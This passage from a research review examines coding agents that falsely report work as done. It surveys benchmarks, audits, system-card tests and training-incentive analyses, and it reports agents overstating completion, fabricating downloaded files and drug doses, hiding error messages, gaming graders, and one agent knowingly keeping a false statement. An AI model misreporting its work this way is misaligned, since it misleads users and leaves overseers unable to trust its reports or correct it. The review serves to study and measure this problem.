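"Unfaithful" is broader than "overclaim" because it includes wrong counts, mistaken explanations of bugs, and claims that the records neither support nor contradict. It is narrower than OverclaimBench's "misleading" because a report that leaves out unfinished work may contain no false statement. The 37% and OverclaimBench's 55% of misleading runs therefore measure different things. Yang and colleagues warn that their figure describes the sampled reports, not the whole collection.

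### What the agents got wrong

To see what kinds of false claims agents make, Yang and colleagues used a separate set of cases in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They could classify 339 of these claims:

| Problem with the claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It overstated success | 69.3% | The agent wrote "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong copy of the project |
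| It misreported an observation | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were ten |
| It gave a faulty explanation | 12.4% | The agent blamed one component for silent audio without isolating it |
| It credited evidence to the wrong thing | 8.3% | The agent said a fix was in a set of changes that had been merged an hour before the fix existed |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims had more than one problem.

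In one case, a user's program kept failing because its database tables were missing. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create them, and told the user that this ensured the tables would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined the routine only after that, and found that it discarded every database statement because each block of statements began with a comment. The agent had edited the code without fixing the problem, and OverclaimBench's check of which files an agent opened would not have caught this.

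Many of the other false claims also came from agents that had done real work. For example, the agent that wrote "Done" had passed 225 tests before it sent the changes to the wrong place.

The 69.3% may partly reflect how the researchers found these claims. Users probably notice a broken feature more readily than a wrong count, and they have less reason to challenge an agent that understates its success. Multiplying 69.3% by 37.24% would not give the share of ordinary reports that overstate success, because the two figures come from different sets of claims.

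After challenging a claim, users needed an average of 4.3 more turns to get the problem dealt with, and agents' logged replies and tool calls took an average of 12.71 minutes. The medians were three turns and 5.57 minutes, but a tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes. These figures include time spent on repairs and unfinished work as well as on correcting the report. They exclude the gaps between an agent's answer and the user's next message, so they don't measure how long users spent reading and testing.

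Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 18% in other sessions. The rate was still 31% when Yang and colleagues excluded the first challenges. Some of that dissatisfaction must come from the broken software itself, which an honest report would not have fixed.

### An automatic checker

Yang and colleagues used these patterns to build FaithDetector, a checker that runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives a complete report and the agent's earlier records, but nothing from afterwards. It picks out the checkable claims, compares each one with the records, and labels it faithful or unfaithful, with evidence and a reason. As a baseline, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

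| | Share of unfaithful claims it caught | Share of its alarms that were right | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 90.9% | 93.06% |
| Simple question | 59.7% | 78.8% | 80.42% |

The F1 score combines the first two columns into one number. For FaithDetector's work on unfaithful claims, it is

2 × 0.870 × 0.909 / (0.870 + 0.909) ≈ 0.889

The same calculation for faithful claims gives 0.972, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. The 93% therefore partly reflects how well the checker identifies faithful claims, which are easier and more common. The checker still missed about one unfaithful claim in eight.

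In one report, an agent said it had built a list with infinite scrolling, but the page loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught the mismatch, but the simple question didn't. In another case, FaithDetector was too strict. It rejected a claim that an installation command had created a file because the agent had not checked for the file afterwards. The human annotators had accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file.

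Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their own labels may contain some of the same errors as the checker's. If the people and the model missed the same false claims, the scores would be too high. The test also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the list of error types.

### What developers complain about

The admitted claims came from an earlier study of developers' complaints, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects, combining SWE-chat with a second public collection, and looked for episodes in which a developer visibly corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. GPT-5.4 extracted the episodes and, in a second pass, discarded nearly half as unsupported, leaving 16,118. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine.

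Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.58% of the episodes. It was the third most common problem, after breaking an explicit instruction (38%) and misreading what the developer wanted (27%). In one episode, a developer asked an agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place. In the next message, the developer reported a database error caused by a missing column.

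The 22.58% is a share of complaints, while Yang and colleagues' 37.24% is a share of all reports, whether or not anyone complained. Suppose developers receive 1,000 reports and 370 contain a false claim. If they complain about 50 of those and make 170 complaints about other things, 37% of the reports contain a false claim, and about 23% of the complaints concern one. Neither percentage is a share of sessions. Tang and colleagues could find several episodes in one session and none in another, and they couldn't count false claims that developers missed or fixed without complaining.

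From February 2025 to April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, but the share that involved inaccurate self-reporting rose. That share can rise even if false reports become less frequent. For example, if episodes fell from 100 to 50 per thousand messages, and those involving false reports fell from 20 to 12, the share would rise from 20% to 24%.

The growing use of command-line programs in the later months may also have contributed to the rise. False reports made up 27% of episodes in these programs, where developers tend to delegate larger jobs, and 20% in code editors. The share still rose within each type of tool, but not by a statistically significant amount.

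The two studies aren't independent. Both use SWE-chat, and Yang and colleagues drew their admitted claims from Tang and colleagues' labels. The version of SWE-chat that Tang and colleagues used covers January to April 2026, and Claude models wrote about 95% of the responses whose model was recorded. The 37% therefore probably applies mainly to Claude models in those months.

### Harder and longer tasks

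Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote about many of the same problems in April 2026, based mostly on his work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He found that on large tasks with loose instructions, Opus 4.5 consistently left something undone and then claimed to have finished. Its final message often listed many achievements, sometimes with tick marks, and played down or omitted the gaps. The model was most likely to skip difficult parts whose omission a reader wouldn't immediately notice.

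In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can pause one job while it works on another. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program went on using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its summary, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility, which made an unfinished conversion sound like a design choice. In another case, a script for setting up new computers printed errors showing that it had failed, but the agent said the task was done.

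Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete much less often. Greenblatt thinks this was mostly because its context window was five times as large, so the problem appeared later in a job. He saw more outright cheating from Opus 4.6, but he had also started giving it tasks that made cheating more likely.

Greenblatt says his use is unusual. He often gives models very difficult work that is hard to check and isn't typical programming, and he lets them run unsupervised for long periods. He expects far fewer of these problems when a developer works closely with an agent on ordinary code. He gives few counts, so his account doesn't establish a general rate. Yang and colleagues' sample suggests that false claims are common in more ordinary sessions too, though many of those may be less serious than an unfinished conversion.

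He gave about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least stop being one of the main obstacles to using the models. He gave about a 45% chance that it would be virtually eliminated. Both forecasts are for tasks as hard for future models as his were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He was more confident that models would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling their work. He thought similar problems were very likely to persist on tasks where even experts disagree about the quality of the work.

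His one-year forecast runs until April 2027. OverclaimBench shows that Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, both released after he made it, still overstated how much they had read. This is some evidence against the problem disappearing quickly, but reviewing a folder of files is different from the work he had in mind.

### The Claude Code audit

Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, reports a case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that closely resembles the invented contracts agent. A user gave Claude Code 80 files to check and fix. It reported that all 80 were done, but it had opened only 11. The story is second-hand, but Nolan writes that OpenAI acknowledged similar behaviour in 2025. The company said its coding agent, Codex, sometimes falsely claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks, including a request to change code that didn't exist.

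A much larger complaint about Claude Code concerned careless work. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, the GitHub user benvanik (2026) analysed 6,852 session files from four projects, covering 30 January to 1 April 2026, and had Claude write up the results. Nolan attributes the analysis to Stella Laurenzo, a director in AMD's AI group.

In the first two weeks, Claude read 6.6 files for every edit it made. From 8 to 23 March, it read 2.0. The share of edits to files it hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. A script that blocked Claude from stopping when it used phrases such as "good stopping point" fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. The lack of earlier firings is weak evidence, because the engineer added the phrases in response to incidents during the bad period. The itemised incidents add up to 149, not 173, and only 18 of them were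 for premature stopping. The largest group, 73, was for disowning faults.

The work changed too. The audit's percentages imply about 1,200 edits in the first two weeks and 15,000 between 8 and 23 March. The engineer expanded to more projects and many more simultaneous sessions in early March, then cut back after 8 March because of the poor results. Some of the new work may have needed less reading. The audit also didn't check whether Claude's final reports were true. An agent that announces a "good stopping point" has stopped early but hasn't necessarily claimed to be finished.

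According to the audit, Anthropic had reduced the model's reasoning and then hidden the reduction from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the setting only hid the reasoning. But he named two changes that could have affected the reasoning's length. On 9 February, Opus 4.6 had begun setting the length of its own reasoning, and in early March its default effort had changed to medium.

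Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* later traced the wider complaints to three product changes:

- On 4 March, it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, which it reversed on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that made Claude lose its earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for over an hour. It fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told Claude to keep final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more detail. It removed the instruction four days later.

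In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) concluded that the models themselves were not to blame. But the three changes don't fully explain the audit. Claude was already reading much less by mid-February, before the first change. The audit's last session came two weeks before the third, the attempt to make Claude more concise, which is the change emphasized in Nolan's article.

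The February change fits the timing better. In a separate post, bcherny described five transcripts from a user whose sessions were all set to high effort. The turns where Claude invented details contained no reasoning, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Five transcripts aren't enough to establish the cause of the wider decline. Still, Anthropic's account shows that product settings can make the same model work less carefully, so rates measured in early 2026 may not hold under different settings.

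### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 examines 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of the model inside the company. In 16 of them (1.8%), Claude reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. In one, it edited a workflow for a revenue report and told the user it had verified the change "end-to-end" after running only static checks and simulations. The workflow failed as soon as the user ran it. In another 41 cases, Claude stated guesses as facts.

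The 1.8% isn't comparable with Yang and colleagues' 37%. Anthropic had Claude search for clear problems or mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make, while Yang and colleagues compared claims with the records and counted small errors as well as serious ones. The model behind the 1.8% was also newer, so the gap could partly reflect improvement, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

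Anthropic also tests whether a model will disclose failures in a summary. It gives the model a transcript of coding work with a clear problem, such as a failing test or a missing feature, and asks for a status report or a description of the code changes. Some requests are neutral, and others begin by telling the model that it seems to have done a great job. The model passes only if it mentions the problem without being asked about it directly.

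Earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. Opus 4.8 did this much less often, and Mythos 5 was slightly worse than Opus 4.8 but still much better than the earlier models.

These rates don't apply to ordinary work, because Anthropic chose transcripts in which the original model had misled the user. The selection may also make some earlier models look worse than they would on fresh transcripts, if those models share habits with the original ones, so part of the improvement could come from the selection.

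### Why does the same model do badly on OverclaimBench?

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Fable 5 has additional safeguards against misuse in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Yet in OverclaimBench, Fable 5 misled the user in 75% of its incomplete reviews, or about 40% of all its runs. The two tests ask for different things:

| | Summary test | OverclaimBench |
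|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | A model in an earlier training run | Fable 5 itself |
| Sign of a problem | A visible failure, such as a failed test | Files that the agent never opened |
| Amount of material | A fairly short transcript | 100 to 519 files |
| What the model has to do | Summarise work that has ended | Do the work, decide when to stop and report on it |

A model could be good at reporting failures that leave an error message in the transcript, such as a failed test, and still be bad at noticing what it skipped, which leaves no such message. If one of the forty contracts wouldn't open, the contracts agent would see an error and could mention it. To disclose the twenty contracts it never tried to open, it would have to compare the full list with what it had read.

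Task length could also matter. Anthropic calls its diligence tests relatively simple "toy" evaluations and says they are less predictive of behavior on long tasks, where Claude is most likely to fail in these ways. It still expects the summary test to show which models will behave better in real use. That ranking could be right even if every model misleads users more often on long tasks.

No published experiment seems to separate these explanations. One test would be to give Mythos 5 a transcript of somebody else's incomplete file review and ask for a summary. If it disclosed the unread files, the problem would probably arise when the model does a long job and then reports on it. If it didn't, missing files would be harder for it to report than failed tests, regardless of who did the work.

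Another test in the same system card shows that disclosure also depends on what the model has to disclose. Anthropic gave models problems whose answers they could easily come across in places they weren't supposed to use. Even when the instructions asked models to report any leaked information, Mythos 5 did not report it in about a quarter of the episodes where it had seen some. When the instructions called using leaked information "cheating", all the Claude models became less likely to mention using it in their final explanations.

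Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, has no section on the summary test. It reports that Opus 5 had the best results of any Claude model so far on Anthropic's automated behaviour audit. It also reports a "surprising number" of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about.

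## Do agents know the work is unfinished when they say it is done?

Agents sometimes know, in the sense that their logs or reasoning record a failure before their report claims success. Other false reports look more like misjudgements, or like closing messages that the agent wrote without checking the work. For most of the false reports counted so far, nobody knows which explanation applies.

### Three explanations for the same false sentence

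The contracts agent opened twenty contracts and wrote that it had reviewed all forty. It may have misjudged the state of the task, for example by losing count. It may have written the kind of message that usually ends a job, without checking whether it was true this time. Or it may have represented the gap internally and concealed it. The user reads the same sentence in each case, so telling the explanations apart takes other evidence:

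| Evidence | Misjudgement | Customary message | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure is easier to see | False reports become rarer | Little change, unless something prompts a check | Little change |
| Someone asks a neutral question just before the report | The agent gets the answer wrong | The agent gets it right | The agent gets it right, or hides the gap here too |
| The agent's reasoning text | It treats the work as complete | It doesn't discuss whether the work is complete | It mentions the gap and a reason to leave it out |

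More than one of these explanations can apply to the same false report. An agent could notice a failed download, misjudge it as unimportant and then write the usual closing message. Observing behaviour alone often isn't enough to tell which explanations apply, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge about the false reports of success in their simulated houses.

### Impossible tasks

One way to make misjudgement less likely is to give the agent a task that visibly fails. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, did this with 200 tasks of five types:

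- The tool for reading the user's file is broken.
- The file opens but doesn't contain the answer.
- The file won't open, but a readable decoy with a similar name is in the same folder.
- The agent has to download a document and then use it, but has no download tool.
- The agent has to download and use a document that doesn't exist.

GPT-5, one of the 11 models tested, also judged the responses. For most tasks, it checked whether the agent had mentioned the failure or disclosed that its answer came from another source. For the decoy tasks, it counted answers that matched the decoy and didn't mention the unreadable file. For the download tasks, it also counted fabricated files, but an agent passed if its response or the file gave any hint that the content was synthetic.

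These are the results for four of the five types, as percentages of tasks:

| Model | Broken reader: failure not reported | Irrelevant file: problem not reported | Decoy used without disclosure | Nonexistent document: failure not reported | Nonexistent document: file fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 35 | 55 | 2.5 | 80 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70 | 87.5 | 57.5 | 72.5 | 65 |
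| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 72.5 | 80 | 55 | 82.5 | 70 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 65 | 80 | 72.5 | 52.5 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 70 | 82.5 | 67.5 | 75 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 72.5 | 35 | 52.5 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70 | 75 | 65 | 60 | 52.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 97.5 | 90 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 55 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.5 | 67.5 | 40 | 42.5 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 62.5 | 75 | 42.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 67.5 | 75 | 90 | 62.5 | 55 |

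When the download tool was missing, agents left the failure unreported in 72% of tasks on average and fabricated the file in 22%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

The logs are better evidence of what the agents had registered than the rates are. In one case, an agent looking for the dose of a drug printed "Dose found: None", then gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation. In the worst cases, agents wrote whole documents, such as medical records, saved them under the requested file names and analysed them as if they had downloaded them. An agent is unlikely to mistake a file it has just written for a download. GPT-5 often wrote substitute files too, but it consistently labelled them as synthetic, so it scored zero in the last column.

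Failing to mention a problem is weaker evidence of concealment than faking a file. Many of the reading tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left little room to mention a broken tool. When Guo and colleagues removed that requirement for three models, the share of unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5.

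Failures to disclose on the reading tasks also fell when the researchers told the same three models not to guess and to report anything unusual. The rates dropped from 64% to 25%, from 83% to 50% and from 78% to 30%. The instruction gave the agents no new information about the files, so in many of these runs they could probably detect the problem but didn't report it unless told to. This is evidence against misjudgement, but it doesn't establish whether the agents were concealing a gap or writing a customary message, because the instruction could change either behaviour.

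### Failures that look like successes

Agents seem to misjudge more often when they get no signal that a step has failed. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for facts that it could get only from a tool, such as an account balance. The tool always returned either an error or the status "ok" with a missing, outdated or garbled value.

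When the tool returned an explicit error, the model gave no dishonest answers under the main prompt. When the tool returned the status "ok", the model answered dishonestly 45.3% of the time if the value had been replaced with "[REDACTED]", 23.3% if the value was corrupted, and 3.5% if the response broke off before the value. "Dishonest" here includes inventing a balance, blaming a nonexistent policy, and passing on a string such as "#Zx!!" as the balance. A model that passes on gibberish has probably failed to check it, since the user can see the problem too.

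The agents in Guo and colleagues' tests often failed to report error messages they received, so a visible error doesn't guarantee an honest report. After an error, those agents could still search the web, open another file or write one, while Sethi and colleagues' model had one question and only one tool for answering it.

Sethi and colleagues then added an instruction to the prompt that the model label the retrieval "OK" or "FAILED" before answering. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%, and the label was right more than 99% of the time. So the model could recognise nearly all of these failures when it had to classify them first. Its original mistakes came more from answering without assessing the tool's response than from being unable to read it, which fits the second explanation best.

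The wording of reports also suggests that agents claim success because that is the customary way to end a task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that agents in a customer-service test used confident closing language whether or not their actions had succeeded. In a second test, with personal apps, agents read information without changing anything and then claimed to have finished. False claims of success were more common on the easier tasks, where agents made them after very little exploration. But an agent that sincerely believed it had finished would sound just as confident, so the wording can't rule out an honest mistake.

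Some false reports from real programming sessions also look like misjudgements. Yang and colleagues describe a case in which a user wanted to see all the serious security findings in a program. The agent raised the default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see them all. But the page sent its own limit of 100 with every search, which overrode the new default. The agent had made a real change but misjudged its effect, and nothing in the account suggests that it knew about the page's limit.

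### What the reasoning text shows

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users often don't see it. The Verge's *OpenAI's new model is better at reasoning and, occasionally, deceiving* describes an early case in which the reasoning included something the answer left out. Researchers asked o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, for a brownie recipe with online references. The model wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't access web addresses, but it didn't tell the user.

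*Trilemma* (2026) describes a much more explicit case. In this experiment, agents represent employees and have to balance honesty, confidentiality and getting the task done. One agent, running on a DeepSeek model, told a group channel that its employee, Alice, had never done a staged rollout (a gradual release of new software), although she had done two. The agent then wrote in its reasoning, "I've now posted a false statement to the channel." It considered correcting the statement publicly but decided not to, reasoning that it harmed nobody else and helped protect Alice. Two other participants later repeated the claim. The agent was candid with Alice about the false statement.

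This is strong evidence that an agent can recognise a falsehood and keep it for a reason, but weak evidence about work reports, because the agent had something confidential to protect and was honest with the person it worked for. The contracts agent had no such secret and misled the user.

Reasoning text can also make an agent seem to know less or more than it does when it writes its report. A model may leave out something that influenced its answer, so it may have had information about a gap that its reasoning never mentions. And an agent that notes a failed download at step 3 may no longer be using that information when it writes its report at step 50. The strongest evidence that an agent knew about a gap would be a note about it written immediately before the report, with a reason for leaving it out.

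### What internal activations show

Researchers can also look for the gap in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They train a probe, a simple classifier, on these numbers. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained one to detect false reports of completion by three small open models. They used 3,210 runs, 940 of which ended in a false report. Many of the tasks were the impossible ones from Guo and colleagues' study.

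The probe combines activations from three points: the first step of the task, the last few steps before the report, and the moment just before the model writes the report. It puts them into one long list of numbers, z, and calculates

risk = sigmoid(w · z + b)

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. The probe separated false reports from faithful ones with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, depending on the model (0.5 is chance). The best language-model judges managed 0.83 to 0.84, although they could read the transcript. Risk was already higher during the work in runs that ended in a false report. In two of the models it rose gradually, and in the third it was high from early on.

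The probe's accuracy doesn't establish that the models knew they were about to mislead, because every false report came from an impossible task, while the faithful reports included many successful runs with working tools. The probe could partly have been detecting blocked tasks. It could even have been telling the two sets of tasks apart, because GPT-5.5 wrote the ones that could succeed. When Xu and colleagues removed the activations from the first step, before any tool had failed, the AUROC fell to between 0.87 and 0.89, so some of the probe's accuracy came from information that can't have been about a failure. A fairer test would compare false reports only with honest reports of failure on the same impossible tasks.

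Even a probe that detected the gap wouldn't show that the gap affected the report. *Claim Laundering* (2026) makes this point about models that score whether an agent's last action took effect. In a simulated web shop, the models' own scores were barely to moderately better than chance (AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.65), while a probe of their activations separated successes from failures perfectly. The paper warns that obvious clues in the text could explain the probe's result. On phone apps, where the clues were harder to find, a classifier using only the text scored 0.59 and the probes scored 0.77 to 0.80. The models' activations contained useful evidence of failure, but their output made poor use of it. Making poor use of evidence is different from concealment, which requires the model to withhold information because of what the user would learn.

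### What agents say when someone asks

Agents often admit a gap at once when a user asks about it directly, as Ryan Greenblatt observed of the Claude models he worked with. If the agent answers correctly without looking anything up, the information was available to it, but it may not have used that information in its first report. For example, an agent asked whether it opened all forty contracts may be counting them for the first time.

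Some admissions show even less. In Yang and colleagues' case of the missing database tables, the agent found its mistake only by re-examining the code. A model may also give in to the user, as the Olmo model did when it abandoned correct answers in Blank and colleagues' sycophancy tests. Training can produce false admissions too. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to confess its faults. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that, in a set of five tests, the model confessed to hallucinations it hadn't produced 11% of the time.

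Denials are just as hard to interpret. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have taken actions that it couldn't have taken, and often defended these claims with elaborate explanations when users challenged them. A model trained to continue text consistently could produce an explanation that fits its earlier claim whether or not it represents the claim as false, so these defenses may not be a cover-up, even though they resemble one.

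Smyth and colleagues recount that OpenAI later trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. GPT-5's zeros on nonexistent documents may reflect this kind of training, but the model still failed to report a broken reader in 62.5% of tasks. The GPT-5.6 models, released after the change, did badly in OverclaimBench. The benchmark's reviews were long but possible to complete, so learning to admit that a task is impossible may not teach a model to admit that it stopped early.

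Checking what a model knows before it makes a false statement gives clearer evidence. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) does this with customer-service agents. It first asks the model a neutral question, such as whether a customer is entitled to a refund to their card. It then gives the same model a business reason to refuse, and counts a false answer to the customer as a lie only if the model answered the neutral question correctly. The rate of such lies varied widely across 18 models. The method rules out simple ignorance, but these agents had a conflict of interest that most work reports don't involve.

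A similar test for work reports could use a transcript in which the agent has opened only twenty of forty contracts, copied just before the final message. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) already holds the failed work fixed so that only the report varies. In one copy, a researcher would switch off the tools and ask how many contracts the agent had opened. In the other, the agent would write its report as usual. If the agent answered "forty" in the first copy, that would be evidence that it had misjudged how much it had done. If it answered "twenty" but claimed forty in its report, the correct number was available to it, though the test would not show whether it had ignored that information or concealed it. Nobody seems to have published this comparison for ordinary work reports.

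### Is it deception?

Guo and colleagues call this behaviour "upward deception", after employees who hide bad news from their superiors. They argue that it differs from hallucination because the transcript often shows the agent recognising that it is blocked and then deciding to substitute or fabricate something. The agent also acts on the fabrication, for example by saving a fake report and then analysing it.

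Their formal definition, however, doesn't require the agent to recognise anything. A run counts as upward deception if

Φ(report) > Φ(transcript)

where Φ is 1 if the report or transcript indicates that the task succeeded and 0 if it doesn't. The contracts agent would satisfy this with a report score of 1 and a transcript score of 0, even if it had honestly lost count. Xu and colleagues use essentially the same inequality, but call the result "completion unfaithfulness" because a transcript alone can't establish intent. Guo and colleagues themselves suggest that the behaviour can arise without any explicit objective to deceive, from training that favours complete-looking answers and from error messages that agents treat as minor.

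The word "deception" seems justified for the agents that found no document, wrote one and told the user they had downloaded it. It isn't justified for every run in the table above, since some agents may have had no room to mention the problem. Concealing a failed download also isn't evidence of a long-term plan, because a model can do that without pursuing any goal beyond the current task. In monitoring its Mythos 5.1 model, Anthropic found no long-horizon strategic deception, though it also found the model less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

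Overclaims are much easier to count than lies because their definition leaves out intent. The contracts agent's sentence is an overclaim under all three explanations, and a user who relies on it is left with the same twenty unread contracts. But a developer can't tell from the count whether clearer error messages would be enough to prevent overclaims, or whether the agent would ignore those too.

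## Why might training reward a false report of success?

A false report can earn more than an honest one if the grader often fails to notice that it is false. Suppose the contracts agent has read twenty of its forty contracts and is about to write its report. The grader gives 0.4 for an honest partial report and 1 for a complete review. If the agent falsely claims to have read all forty, the grader notices 30% of the time and gives 0. On average, the false claim earns

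0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

which beats 0.4. Honesty would pay better only if the grader caught more than 60% of false claims. A grader that still caught only 30% could instead deduct points. If a caught claim scores −c, the average is 0.7 − 0.3c, which falls below 0.4 once c is greater than 1.

If an agent occasionally reports success falsely at first, reinforcement learning will make these false reports more common, even if the agent never works out that they earn reward.

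If an honest partial report earns h, the grader has to catch more than (1 − h)/(1 + c) of the false claims:

| Honest partial report earns | Detection needed if a caught claim scores 0 | Detection needed if it scores −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| 0 | 100%, and then only a tie | 50% |

On a harder task, an honest agent can report less success, so the grader has to be more accurate to avoid rewarding a false report. This fits an observation by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that agents oversell their work most on tasks that are both difficult and hard to check.

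Real graders miss some kinds of false claims predictably, not by chance as in the example. Suppose a grader always catches false claims about how many contracts the agent opened and never catches false claims about how carefully it read them. If the two kinds are equally common at first, the grader catches half of all false claims, but a model can learn to make only the second kind. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a finding that a checker's systematic false positives can make training collapse in ways its overall error rate doesn't predict. It also describes coding runs in which a model went back to solving problems honestly for a while, then settled on a hack when honest solving earned too little reward.

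### Graders who see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses preference training when the person comparing two runs sees only some of what happened, such as a log. The person forms a belief about the rest and judges each run by the value they expect it to have. Standard training treats those judgments as if they were based on the run's real value, so with enough comparisons it favours the agent whose work looks best to the person.

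Let G(s) be the real value of a run s, and G_obs(s) the value the person expects from what they saw. The overestimation error is

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

Suppose reading twenty contracts is worth 20 points and reading forty is worth 40. A person who sees a clean log is 80% sure the agent read all forty and 20% sure it read only twenty. They expect a value of 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 20 = 36, so if the agent read only twenty, the overestimation error is 16.

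An agent shows "deceptive inflation" relative to a reference agent if, on average, evaluators overestimate its work by more and the work looks better to them. This definition doesn't require intent to deceive. Lang and colleagues proved that if the way of acting that looks best isn't the best one, an agent trained to look best must show deceptive inflation, "overjustification", or both. Overjustification means accepting a worse result to keep the work from looking worse than it is.

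In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then install a second package, CUDA. It can also add a command that discards error messages. The person sees only the log, so if the log doesn't mention CUDA, either the agent never tried to install it or it tried, failed and hid the error. In a simulation where the person thought these equally likely, the trained agent hid its errors. In another, where the person was 90% sure that a log that didn't mention CUDA meant a hidden failure, the agent attempted the installation openly, although skipping it would have been better.

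In another example, the package NumPy installs silently and logs only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as no installation. When the person was 90% sure that silence meant success, the trained agent skipped the installation. This example is closer to the contracts agent's case, because leaving a contract unopened also produces no error message.

The proof assumes unlimited data and perfect training, so it doesn't show how far real training would go in the same direction. It also assumes that the person judging the agent's work doesn't know how the agent tends to behave. A perfect reasoner who knew exactly how often the agent hid errors would judge its work correctly on average. The proof also assumes that what the person sees depends only on the state of the computer, so it applies more directly to a hidden error message than to a false statement in the agent's report. Switching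 to DPO wouldn't help, because DPO learns from the same comparisons.

Halstead and Westover apply a similar argument to false claims about method. When a user asks a model to reason in a certain way, the reward model has no access to the reasoning. Other things being equal, it should therefore give the highest score to an answer that claims to have followed the instructions, whether or not the claim is true. The claim is risky if the answer is wrong, because admitting to a shortcut might reduce the penalty. In their factoring example, o3-mini gave a false account of its method more often when a comment revealed that the number was prime. That fits the incentive, since the comment made a wrong answer less likely. But a model that has been given the answer also has less need to do the work, and so more opportunity to misreport its method.

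### More convincing without being more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on flawed rewards makes it better at fooling people. They used two small models that are now very old. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. For the questions, they tried a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise.

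The researchers then paid 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The percentages are before and after training:

| | Questions, judgments of similar arguments | Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | Programs, two simple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
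| People's judgments that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. The last row covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so people weren't just seeing a different set of mistakes. The students weren't trying less hard either, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

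The trained question-answering model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the students' own tests, which it had never seen. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This comparison is the best evidence that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general. But the people judged answers and programs, not accounts of what an agent had done.

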